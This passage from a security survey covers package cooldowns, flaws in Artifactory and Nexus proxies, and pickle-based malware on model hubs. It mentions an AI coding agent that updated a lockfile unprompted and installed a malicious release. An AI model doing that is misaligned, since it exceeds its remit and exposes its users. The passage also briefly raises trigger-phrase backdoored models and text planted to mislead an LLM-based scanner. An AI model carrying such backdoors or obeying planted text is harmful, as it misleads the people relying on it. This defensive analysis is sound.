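Many installers now have this feature built in. Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) traces its spread through pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm, uv, pip and others between September 2025 and mid-2026, under at least fourteen different setting names. Setting the rule once at the proxy avoids dealing with these different names and also covers install commands that developers run outside any project, but it covers only traffic that goes through the proxy. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that updated a lockfile on its own initiative and installed a malicious release, in an experimental project outside the company's monitoring.

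A proxy should apply the waiting period for new releases to its version list as well as to downloads. If the list still contains yesterday's release, the installer will choose it, and the build will fail when the proxy refuses the file. If the proxy omits that release, the installer picks the newest version old enough to qualify.

This requires a reliable publication date for every release. PyPI has included upload times in its index since 2022, but npm includes them only in a longer form of its metadata, which can be several megabytes for a popular package. Nesbitt notes that GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, dates one kind of release by when the author wrote the code, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. An attacker might also add a new file to an old release. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects uploads to releases more than 14 days old.

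Companies usually exempt their own packages from the waiting period, because developers don't want to wait a week for a colleague's change. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes exempting the company's entire private registry, and advises readers to think carefully before doing the same if their registry also mirrors public packages. Artifactory's virtual repositories mirror public packages, so a developer who exempts the virtual address in her installer's settings switches off the wait for everything on PyPI. The exemption has to apply to the local repository behind that address.

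### What a seven-day wait blocks and delays

Suppose a malicious release appears on PyPI on a Monday morning and PyPI removes it within a day. Without a wait, any build that requests the newest version that morning installs it. A seven-day wait prevents this because PyPI removes the release before it would become available the following Monday.

Now suppose that on the same Monday a library's developers release a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The rule also holds the fix back until the following Monday, leaving the company exposed for seven more days. Ten such fixes a year would add 70 days of exposure, counted separately for each package, compared with 30 under a three-day wait. If an administrator can approve each urgent fix within four hours, the total drops to at most 40 hours. How quickly the company approves exceptions therefore matters far more than whether the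 wait is three days or seven.

Some tools make exceptions to the waiting period automatically. Dependabot opens security updates immediately, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait when the version in use has a published security warning. An exception should be based on a published warning, not on the release notes, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Exempting one version is also safer than permanently exempting the whole package.

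Projects that delay dependency updates often choose seven days, though not always after careful thought. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted a cooldown by April 2026. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. Automated warnings from configuration checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one such checker, zizmor, flags anything under seven days by default. Dependabot itself began waiting three days by default in July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

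### How quickly malicious releases are found

Malicious versions of popular packages rarely last a day. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to release infected versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI received the first complaint 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the release after 2 hours 32 minutes. A similar attack on the telnyx package lasted 3 hours 42 minutes. Google reports that, in the same month, npm removed malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, within three hours.

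Even in such a short period, users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Waiting one day before installing a new version would have protected all of those machines.

William Woodruff, who popularised the idea of waiting periods in November 2025, reviewed ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, according to Nesbitt. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, most of which a waiting period could have filtered out. Both reviews cover attacks that people noticed and wrote about, which favours attacks caught quickly. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but it measures those times from the report, not the upload.

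Obscure malicious packages can stay available much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole AWS credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. In the data from Guo and colleagues, 28% of malicious packages went undiscovered for more than two months. A seven-day wait is a good defence against a hijacked popular package because many people are watching it. It is a poor defence against a typosquat that hardly anyone looks at, for which an allowlist works better.

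The hijacks are becoming more frequent, partly because some npm malware now spreads by itself. StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, counted 56 compromises of trusted components in the year to August 2026, 50 of them since February.

### The free-rider objection

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people don't wait. Those people install the malicious release, discover they have been hacked and raise the alarm, and everyone else benefits. If everyone waited seven days, he argues, the system could not last.

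Supporters of waiting reply that scanners and security researchers find much of this malware by examining new releases, without falling victim to it. PyPI's record partly supports each side. In the telnyx case, warnings from trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine. For LiteLLM, PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, some of whom may well have been victims. If everyone waited, those reports would probably come later, and waiting would protect only against malware that the scanners could catch.

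Paterson's proposal also depends on scanners. He wants registries to hold every new release in an upload queue before the public can install it, as Debian does for two to ten days before a package enters its testing version. Automated tools and volunteers would examine the release during that time, and the maintainers would get a notice, which could alert them to a release they hadn't authorised. If scanners can catch malicious releases in a queue, before anyone has installed them, they can also catch them when everyone waits to install. His objection to waiting is therefore stronger as a point about fairness than as a prediction that waiting will fail. The queue would still be better in practice, because it protects people who never change a setting. gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, already offers a 48-hour delay to anyone who adds a suffix to its address.

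Attackers may adapt to either system. insanitybit (2025) expects them to in *On dependency cooldowns*, and Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls age a weak indicator of trust. Sonatype sells a rival approach, but the point is fair, because malware that does nothing for eight days will outlast a seven-day wait unless someone reads the code in the meantime. A company that adds its own scanner at the proxy gets both the delay and an inspection, without relying on strangers to install the release first. An intruder with administrator rights on that proxy could turn off both the wait and the scanner.

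## 2021 to 2025: Security flaws in the proxy software itself

An intruder can exploit a flaw in a proxy's code to gain administrator rights on the proxy. Researchers found many flaws in proxy software from 2021 to 2025, and most fall into a few classes.

### Why proxy software is hard to secure

Artifactory and Nexus need more code than a simple file server, which only sends the bytes it stores. They support dozens of package formats, and each format needs its own code because it has its own rules for naming files, listing versions and pointing to downloads.

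Michael Stepankin of GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for flaws in open-source software, examined Nexus, Artifactory and Reposilite, a smaller open-source program. All three can act as proxies for Maven, a Java build tool. He presented the results in November 2024 and describes them in GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories*. The products unpack archives, read project files, work out dependencies, look for malware and display the contents to administrators, so they run complicated code on files that a stranger may have written.

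Caching also gives an attacker an easy way to deliver those files. Uploading a file to a company's private repository requires an account with upload permission. With a proxy, the attacker can instead publish the file on a public registry and request it through the proxy, which will fetch and store it. If the company allows anonymous access, the attacker can make that request without logging in. Anonymous access has been off by default in new Artifactory installations since version 7.0.0, but an administrator can turn it on.

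Stepankin found a simple example in Nexus 2 and Reposilite. Both displayed files from inside packages at the same web address as their administration pages. If an administrator opened a malicious file in the browser, a script in it could act with the administrator's rights. A server can prevent this by instructing the browser to treat such files as coming from an unrelated site, or to download them instead of displaying them.

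The credentials stored in a proxy make a break-in more valuable to an attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5764* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how Nexus 3 encrypted the secrets in its configuration database, such as email server passwords and users' access tokens. Up to version 3.72.0, it used a passphrase written into the program, which administrators could change only when the server first started. Servers that kept the default all had the same passphrase, so anyone who stole a copy of the database could decrypt the secrets.

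### SSRF: when the client chooses the destination

A caching proxy fetches files from other servers, so server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a constant risk. The flaw arises when the programmer assumes that clients will only request addresses belonging to the configured upstream, so the server doesn't check.

Nexus 2 had a feature, on by default, for browsing an upstream's files. GitHub Security Lab discovered that a client could supply any full URL and Nexus would send a request there, without requiring a login. Because Nexus reused the upstream's connection settings, it also sent the upstream's stored password if the destination server requested one.

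An attacker can use SSRF to reach internal services that trust the proxy. On a cloud server, one of these is the metadata service, where the server can get temporary login keys for the company's cloud account.

Stepankin reported the flaw in December 2024, about six months before Sonatype ended support for Nexus 2. Sonatype replied in September 2025 that it would not release a fix. Sonatype (2025) advised customers to move to Nexus 3 or, failing that, to remove the feature and put the server behind a firewall that limits its outbound connections.

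Sending every outgoing request through a single piece of code that checks the destination is a more general fix than removing one feature, because it also covers other features that make requests. Sonatype (2026) added such a check to Nexus 3 in January 2026, after a researcher showed that an administrator could point a proxy repository at internal addresses. The check always blocks the cloud metadata address. It can also block all private network addresses, with exceptions for a company's internal upstreams, but administrators have to turn this on. Sonatype had planned to turn this blocking on by default in version 3.90.0 but dropped that plan in February.

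Six months later, Sonatype (2026) disclosed that the check had not covered redirects. An approved upstream could redirect a file request to another address, and Nexus would follow the redirect without checking that address. Sonatype fixed SSRF flaws in other features that made connections without proper checks, including the code that retrieves security certificates, webhooks (automatic notifications to another server), and the test for email settings. A central check works only if programmers can't open a connection without it and it runs again at every redirect.

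Blocking private addresses also protects only the company's internal network, so a client can still use the proxy to reach a public website. If the proxy is the only way out of an isolated network, access has to be limited to an allowlist of approved upstreams. A firewall outside the proxy should enforce the allowlist in case the proxy's own check has a gap.

JFrog's advisories from before 2026 understate Artifactory's security flaws. The list, which goes back to December 2021, contains no SSRF flaws until July 2026, then six within a month. Three of those six affected every release before 7.111.18, so they had existed for some time without being reported.

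### Cache poisoning: one address, two meanings

When a client requests a file that isn't in the cache, the proxy and the upstream server each interpret the address. The proxy uses it to choose the name under which to store the file, and the upstream uses it to choose which file to send. The proxy relies on both interpretations referring to the same file.

CVE-2024-6915, which Stepankin found in Artifactory, broke that assumption. Artifactory treated part of the address as optional settings and ignored it when naming the file, but forwarded the whole address upstream. Some upstreams used that part to select a different file, which Artifactory then stored under the first file's name. Every later client that asked for the first file got the wrong one.

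Stepankin demonstrated the flaw with two harmless npm packages, is-even and is-odd. He made Artifactory store the description of is-odd, including the link to its code, as the description of is-even. When he installed is-even, the npm client warned that the names didn't match but downloaded and ran is-odd anyway. The client would have rejected the substitute only if the project's lockfile already contained the right hash for is-even.

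Five of the eight public upstream services Stepankin listed, including npm and Docker's registry, interpreted addresses in a way that made the attack possible. PyPI, RubyGems and Maven Central did not. GitHub reports less serious mismatches in how addresses were interpreted in nearly every product he tested, but most only let an attacker create files with strange names that no client would request.

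According to the timeline from GitHub Security Lab (2024), JFrog released a fix on 5 August 2024, a week after the report. JFrog rated the flaw critical and paid $5,000, which GitHub gave to charity. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made the day after the fix. CISA knew of no attacks but judged that attackers could automate them.

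For customers who couldn't upgrade, JFrog suggested turning off anonymous access or removing the anonymous account's permission to add files to the cache. Either change blocked anonymous attackers, but an attacker using an employee's account with the right permissions could still poison the cache for everyone else.

The proxy has to interpret each address only once to remove the cause. It should convert the address to a standard form, reject anything that doesn't fit, and use the result for the permission check, the cache name and the upstream request. It can also compare the name and version inside a package with the name under which it is about to store the package. This comparison would have caught is-odd even if the address handling had failed, but it wouldn't catch a malicious package that contains the expected name.

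### Unsafe deserialization: when data chooses the code

Programs hold information in memory as objects, such as a user record with a name and a list of permissions. To save an object or send it elsewhere, a program turns it into a string of bytes, and another program later rebuilds it. In some formats, including Java's built-in one, the bytes specify what kind of object to build, and building certain kinds runs code. An attacker who writes the bytes can therefore choose which code runs. A large product such as Artifactory includes many outside libraries, which give the attacker more code to choose from.

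CVE-2022-0573, an Artifactory flaw that JFrog published in May 2022, has a severity score of 8.8. Artifactory deserialized objects supplied by users without checking them properly, so anyone with an ordinary account could crash the server, gain more rights or run programs on it. A program running inside Artifactory can generally read whatever Artifactory can, so permissions on individual repositories offer little protection against it.

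Developers wrongly assumed that a logged-in user would send only the kind of object the program was designed to receive. Blocking the kinds known to be dangerous is a weak fix because researchers keep finding new ones. Accepting only a short list of permitted kinds is safer. The safest option is to use a format such as JSON, limit messages to text, numbers and lists, and have the receiving program's own code determine what to build from them.

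JFrog released the 2022 fix for twelve version lines of Artifactory 7, presumably because many customers were still running old ones. In July 2026, it disclosed another deserialization flaw, this time in the code that handles packages. AI models saved in Python's pickle format pose the same danger to whoever loads them.

### Files that end up in the wrong directory

An archive such as a ZIP file contains a name for each file in it, and the name can include a path to a parent folder. A program that extracts the files without checking their names may write outside the intended folder.

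Reposilite made this mistake when it unpacked documentation for Java packages. An attacker could publish an archive on a public registry and use it to overwrite any file the Reposilite server could write to, including other packages. The attacker could also add a plugin, which Reposilite would then run. Most of the products in Stepankin's study avoided the problem by unpacking archives in memory rather than on disk.

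Artifactory had a file-writing flaw, CVE-2023-42661, which JFrog published in March 2024. A logged-in user could write files to the server and possibly run code on it. The flaw's severity score of 7.2 is based on an attacker who already has extensive rights.

The same flaw can occur in programs that read files. In May 2024, Sonatype disclosed that anyone who could connect to a Nexus 3 server could download any file from it without logging in (Sonatype, 2024). The flaw affected every version up to 3.68.0. Eight days after the announcement, Sonatype learned that working demonstrations of the attack were public. The flaw was unrelated to package formats. Sonatype's temporary fix was to delete the line in the built-in web server's settings that specified the location of static files.

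The same versions of Nexus 3 used the built-in passphrase to encrypt stored secrets. An attacker could probably have used one flaw to download the configuration database and the other to decrypt the secrets in it, although neither advisory describes this combination. Sonatype told customers to replace the credentials for any service connected to Nexus, which was sensible even for customers who saw no signs of an attack.

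Nexus 2 had a flaw because it stored internal records in the same directory tree as the packages. Nexus blocked the usual route to these records, but GitHub Security Lab found that it did not properly restrict access to them. An attacker could change a record so that Nexus treated a package's file as a template and ran the code in it. Sonatype published the flaw as CVE-2024-5082 in November 2024 and fixed it in version 2.15.2.

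Sonatype and Stepankin disagreed about how hard this was to exploit. Sonatype (2024) described an attacker who had an account with permission to publish. Stepankin argued that a proxy repository removed the need for such an account, because an attacker could publish the file upstream and make Nexus fetch it. He did not test publishing to a live upstream, but his reasoning follows from how a proxy works, and a cautious administrator should have assumed he was right. CrowdSec has collected reports of attempted attacks since March 2025, and its page *Nexus Repository* (2024) attributes them to 151 internet addresses. Most of the activity appears to be scanning for vulnerable servers, so the number doesn't show how many break-ins succeeded.

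A server can prevent these file-writing flaws by working out each file's final location before writing it and refusing any location outside the intended directory. If the server stores files under their hashes, it doesn't need to trust supplied names. Internal records belong in a database, separate from anything a client can upload. The proxy can also run under an operating-system account that can't change the proxy's programs or plugins.

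### Tokens and permissions

Artifactory issues access tokens, strings that a person or build server presents instead of a password. CVE-2024-4142, published in May 2024 and rated critical, was a flaw in how Artifactory created these tokens. It let a user with few rights become an administrator, and where anonymous access was on, someone with no account could do the same. JFrog attributes the flaw to improper checking of input but gives no details. The service probably accepted a value from the request that it should have looked up in its own records.

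A token service should determine a requester's rights itself and never issue a token that exceeds them. Every service that receives a token must check who signed it, whether it has expired and what it permits. In one flaw that JFrog disclosed in 2026, Artifactory checked the signature and issuer but not what the token permitted.

Permission checks can also fail in a single feature. Artifactory's copy function didn't apply the permission rules correctly (CVE-2021-41834), so an ordinary user could copy any artifact whose location they knew, including those they weren't allowed to read. Correcting that function fixes one case, but a product with separate code for dozens of package formats has many similar functions. A better design checks permissions where the server reads and writes files, so that the check covers every feature, and refuses access unless a rule permits it.

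Published severity ratings can be misleading. CVE-2022-0668 let someone without an account bypass Artifactory's login and possibly gain further rights, yet JFrog rated it medium, with a score of 5.3. That score reflects only a limited leak of information, which is hard to reconcile with the description. A company that patches only high and critical flaws would have left this one unpatched.

### What the number of known flaws can show

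JFrog published 19 Artifactory flaws between December 2021 and the end of 2025. Security teams at Apple and Michelin reported 12 of them. JFrog published none in 2025, then more than 40 in five weeks of July and August 2026. These totals mostly reflect how hard people were looking. Artifactory can't have been free of flaws in 2025, because many of the flaws published in 2026 affected older versions.

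For the same reason, they are a poor basis for choosing between Artifactory and Nexus. Sonatype's *Security Advisories* lists 11 new Nexus 3 flaws on 2 December 2026, including SSRF, cache poisoning and missing permission checks. A vendor that looks for flaws and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither. It is more useful to ask whether the same class of flaw keeps returning after a fix, as several classes have in each product.

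### Scans of registries exposed to the internet

An attacker doesn't need a software flaw if the owner has left the server open. Aqua Security, which sells tools for finding such mistakes, searched the internet for Artifactory, Nexus and other servers that store packages or container images. It counted a server as accessible if outsiders could reach at least the login page, and as open to anonymous users if they could read or write without an account. It then looked at how far an attacker could get.

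Aqua Security's *Aqua Nautilus Discovers 250 Million Artifacts Exposed via Misconfigured Registries* (2023) reports 250 million exposed artifacts and 65,600 container images. The first number is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because one large technology company's registry held over 240 million of those artifacts, according to Aqua Security's *Fortune 500 at Risk*. The researchers got into that registry with an active key found in a container image on another, misconfigured server. A developer had set up the environment for a side project, against company rules. The key also allowed uploads, so an attacker could have both read and replaced the company's software.

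The other counts are more informative, though each leaves something open.

| What Aqua Security found | Count | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts containing at least one password, key or token | 1,400 | How many of these still worked |
| Hosts revealing private addresses of databases and other services | 156 | Whether an outsider could reach those services |
| Registries with critical weaknesses such as a default administrator password | 57, of which 15 let the researchers in as administrator | Whether anyone else had logged in |
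| Artifact registries that permitted uploads | More than 2,100 | Whether any client would install what a stranger uploaded |

Trend Micro's researchers found the same kind of exposure in a separate search. De Oliveira and Fiser's *Exposed Container Registries* reports that they downloaded more than 20,000 container images, over 9 TB of data, from registries that required no login.

Neither scan can show what share of all registries is badly configured, because nobody knows how many exist. An open registry isn't always a mistake either, since some companies publish software this way on purpose. One company told Aqua Security that a token Aqua had found was meant to be public, though the company later required users to register and gave their tokens expiry dates.

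Internet scans also miss any proxy that accepts connections only from machines inside a company's network. Such a proxy is safer from outsiders, but its owner may be slower to patch it for that reason, and a client inside the network can still exploit its flaws.

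## 2022 to 2026: Securing the models and datasets on public hubs

Some AI models run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads them. The usual cause is unsafe deserialization, as in the Artifactory flaws, but with a model the code runs on the user's own machine. By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted over two million models and 1.5 million datasets.

### How loading a model can run code

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. In principle, a program can load a model just by reading those numbers into memory. But many researchers save their models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for saving objects, because it can store almost anything. The machine-learning library PyTorch uses pickle by default.

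A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order. Most are harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But one kind imports a function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the file can only refer to existing functions, not define new ones. This offers little protection, because Python has built-in functions that run any text as a program. The code runs while the file is loading, before the user uses the model.

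Some newer formats describe a model in JSON, a plain text data format, and look safer than they are. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two libraries that do this, Keras and Skops. In both, the JSON names the code the library should load, and neither library checked those names strictly enough. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, all of which the developers have since fixed. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on Keras's "safe mode", because "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

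Configuration files can also contain templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to fill in, such as the layout of a chat model's prompts. Template languages usually also allow small expressions. If the program evaluates these without limiting what the expressions can access, whoever wrote the template can run code.

A repository may also include ordinary Python files, often because the standard libraries don't support the model's design. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub, runs such files as part of its normal operation. Datasets can include scripts too. Digregorio and colleagues cite an earlier study that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models and several malicious dataset scripts.

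### What safetensors removes

In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only weights. A header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the raw numbers follow. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a safetensors file can't run code the way a pickle can. Hugging Face reports that the security company Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

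Safetensors protects only the weights file. The user still needs code to build the model around the weights, and if that code comes from a Python file in the same repository, it is as dangerous as before. The format also has no effect on what the model learned. Someone could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and it would still do so after being loaded safely from a safetensors file.

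Many popular repositories still contain pickle files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%, but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while *PickleBall* included older ones. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable, but the second suggests that most publishers of popular new models now avoid pickle.

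But old files will remain in use for years. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it. Kellas and colleagues also found people redistributing adapted versions of models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 with an extra pickle file that holds the training settings.

### What Hugging Face checks

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the Hub scans every file each time someone uploads a change, which can take a few minutes. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for known malware. A separate scanner reads each pickle file without loading it, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights any that look suspicious. The Hub also shows results from Protect AI and JFrog scanners and, since October 2025, from the malware analysis service VirusTotal (2025). According to Cisco's *AI supply chain*, the company provides malware scanning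 for every public file.

The Hub then gives each file one label based on the most severe result. If a file is unsafe, the Hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it, so a flagged file may stay available for some time.

Other controls apply to people and accounts. Gated access requires users to request permission before they can download a model, which limits who gets it but doesn't affect whether it is safe to load. Publishers can also sign their commits with a private key, and the Hub marks valid signatures with a "Verified" badge. Hugging Face notes that this guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe. Signing still helps against an attacker who has stolen a publisher's password but not the signing key, as long as users notice that the badge is missing.

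Organisations on Hugging Face can give each member a read, write, contributor or admin role. The company's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* presents these roles as a way to stop one hijacked account from compromising the whole organisation. Larger customers can also group repositories and restrict each group to certain members.

### How well the scanners work

Digregorio and colleagues tested the Hub's scanners by uploading 11 files, with Hugging Face's permission. Seven were malicious, including one for each of the six flaws the team had discovered, which had been public for several weeks by then. The Hub labelled four of the seven "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the seventh. It also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe".

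Both malicious files labeled "Safe" used a format that none of the scanners supported, so a label such as "not scanned" would have been more accurate. The sample is far too small to estimate a detection rate, but it shows that "Safe" can mean no scanner could examine the file.

Users seem to trust these scans. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models were more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners.

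Qin and colleagues ran a much larger test, comparing three existing scanners with their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless pickle-based models and 92 malicious ones. The last two columns cover only the models that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Models it could read, of 1,051 | Malicious models it missed | Harmless models it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% |
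| Fickling | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan's 0% miss rate overstates its performance because it excludes seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could read. ModelScan missed seven of the malicious models it read and couldn't read nine others, so it caught 76 of the 92, or 83%. A company that uses either scanner should block any file it can't read.

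Fickling flagged nearly everything because its default list of permitted functions is very short, and ordinary models use many functions from machine-learning libraries. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes changes meant to suit AI developers, so other settings may produce fewer false alarms.

The false alarms matter because malicious models are rare. Suppose a company brings in 1,001 pickle models a year and one is malicious. At the rates in the table, PickleScan would flag about 287 of the harmless models and DITTO about seven. An analyst who has cleared 200 false alarms may not look closely at the alert for the malicious model.

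Hugging Face's own scan labels can flag harmless files. Among 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, Qin and colleagues found 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a common Python function for looking up part of an object by name. Attackers use the same function, so a scanner that checks only function names can't distinguish these models from malicious ones.

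DITTO also records how a model file would use each suspicious function, by working through the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then asks a language model whether that use is normal for rebuilding a model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners.

DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1 nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also write text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack when the researchers tried this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers built the benchmark themselves and included attacks they had discovered, so DITTO's lead over its rivals might be smaller in an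 independent test.

Vendors' figures need similar care. JFrog advertises 96% fewer false positives, yet its scanner was the one that marked both harmless files "Unsafe" in the test by Digregorio and colleagues. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, a review of the company's first months of scanning the Hub, reports 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. These are warnings, and scanners flag harmless files so often that the count can't be used to estimate how much malware the Hub contains.

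Most scanners rely on blocklists of dangerous functions, and attackers can look for functions that aren't on the list. A researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* made this objection after the security company ReversingLabs identified two malicious models on the Hub. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a new attack that evaded ten scanners 63% of the time and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which is now on by default for many users.

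### Restricting what a model can do as it loads

A restricted loader permits a fixed list of functions and stops loading if a file calls for anything else, whether or not the file is malicious. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6.

The restricted loader's list of permitted items is too short for some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model the loader would refuse. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some developers therefore switch the restriction off inside their own libraries, as those of the text-processing library flair did, and users may never find out.

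Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to tailor the allowlist to each library. It analyses a library's source code to work out which types of object its models contain and which functions restore them. During loading, PickleBall replaces anything outside that list with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model tries to use it. A model can still load if the replaced object was only a leftover record from training.

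The PickleBall paper tests its tool on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. It also tests PyTorch's loader, ModelScan, and ModelTracer, which loads a model and monitors what it does.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped, of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
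| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall stopped all 84 models labeled malicious and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%), compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mainly because their models use inconsistent names for the same code. Excluding YOLO models, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 harmless models (96%). Qin and colleagues later found that one of the models labeled malicious was harmless, which barely changes the comparison.

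ModelScan did about equally well in both studies, but Qin and colleagues reused all 336 of these models in their benchmark, which weakens the confirmation.

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and slowed loading by less than 3% on average. An attacker might still do harm by combining functions that PickleBall permits. Its list for the newer YOLO library allows 1,816 imports, although the models in the test used only 63. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack in 2025, but they don't rule one out.

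### A familiar name with a new owner

A scanner can't determine whether a model comes from the publisher the user intended. If a Hugging Face user deletes their account, anyone can register its name, as with deleted projects on PyPI.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit a deleted account's name. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so users notice no change. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name, the redirect stops working and those users receive the attacker's model. If the owner instead deletes the account without moving its models, downloads fail for a while, which may alert someone.

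Saraf and Balassiano, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both cloud services let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue, and both still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the model from the catalogue, they got into the environment where it was running. They then removed the code.

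Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to Hugging Face models under names that anyone could claim. They don't report any criminal use of the method. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for abandoned models, and it no longer lets customers deploy the ones it finds. But when they published in September 2025, anyone who fetched models by name alone was still exposed.

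### Pinning a model to an exact revision

Users can protect themselves by pinning the revision, which means requesting a full commit identifier instead of the main branch, whose contents can change at any time. A stranger who takes over a model's name can upload a new model but can't practically give it the old identifier, because Git computes that identifier from the repository's contents and history. The pinned download then fails instead of fetching the stranger's model.

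Like hash pinning, pinning a version doesn't help if that version was malicious from the start. If the owner deletes the repository, the pinned version disappears too, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a copy of important models in a store the company controls. A compromised proxy could also return different files for the right identifier. To detect this, a team has to record and check the hashes of the files themselves.

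### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Attackers can publish malicious code under a new name similar to a genuine model's instead of taking over an old name. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost exactly. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository.

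HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a script that pretended to load a model while it fetched malware from another server. On Windows, the malware stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack didn't depend on pickle, so a safe format for the weights would not have prevented it. Because the malware was stored outside the repository, the attacker could replace it at any time without changing a file that the Hub would scan.

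In under 18 hours, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two simple patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The downloads averaged nearly four per second, which a script could easily produce.

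The download count therefore can't show how many people the attack harmed. Someone who downloaded the files also had to run the script on Windows, and HiddenLayer gives no number of victims. Counts can be misleading even when nobody is cheating, because an automated build may download the same model hundreds of times, while a caching proxy may download it once for hundreds of people. A sudden jump in the count might be a reason to investigate. A high count shows that many requests reached the Hub, not that anyone has checked the model, although the trending list encourages people to treat it as evidence of that.

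HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with an almost identical script. All six had been on Hugging Face since 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery. Hugging Face removed the Privacy Filter imitation after HiddenLayer's report. HiddenLayer recommends that anyone who ran the script wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

### Access tokens in public files

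A stolen access token can be more useful to an attacker than an imitation, because a token with write permission lets the attacker publish under the real name. Developers sometimes leak tokens, for example by uploading a notebook or settings file that contains one to a public repository. The owner then has to revoke the token. Deleting the file isn't enough, because the earlier commit still contains the token and someone may already have copied it.

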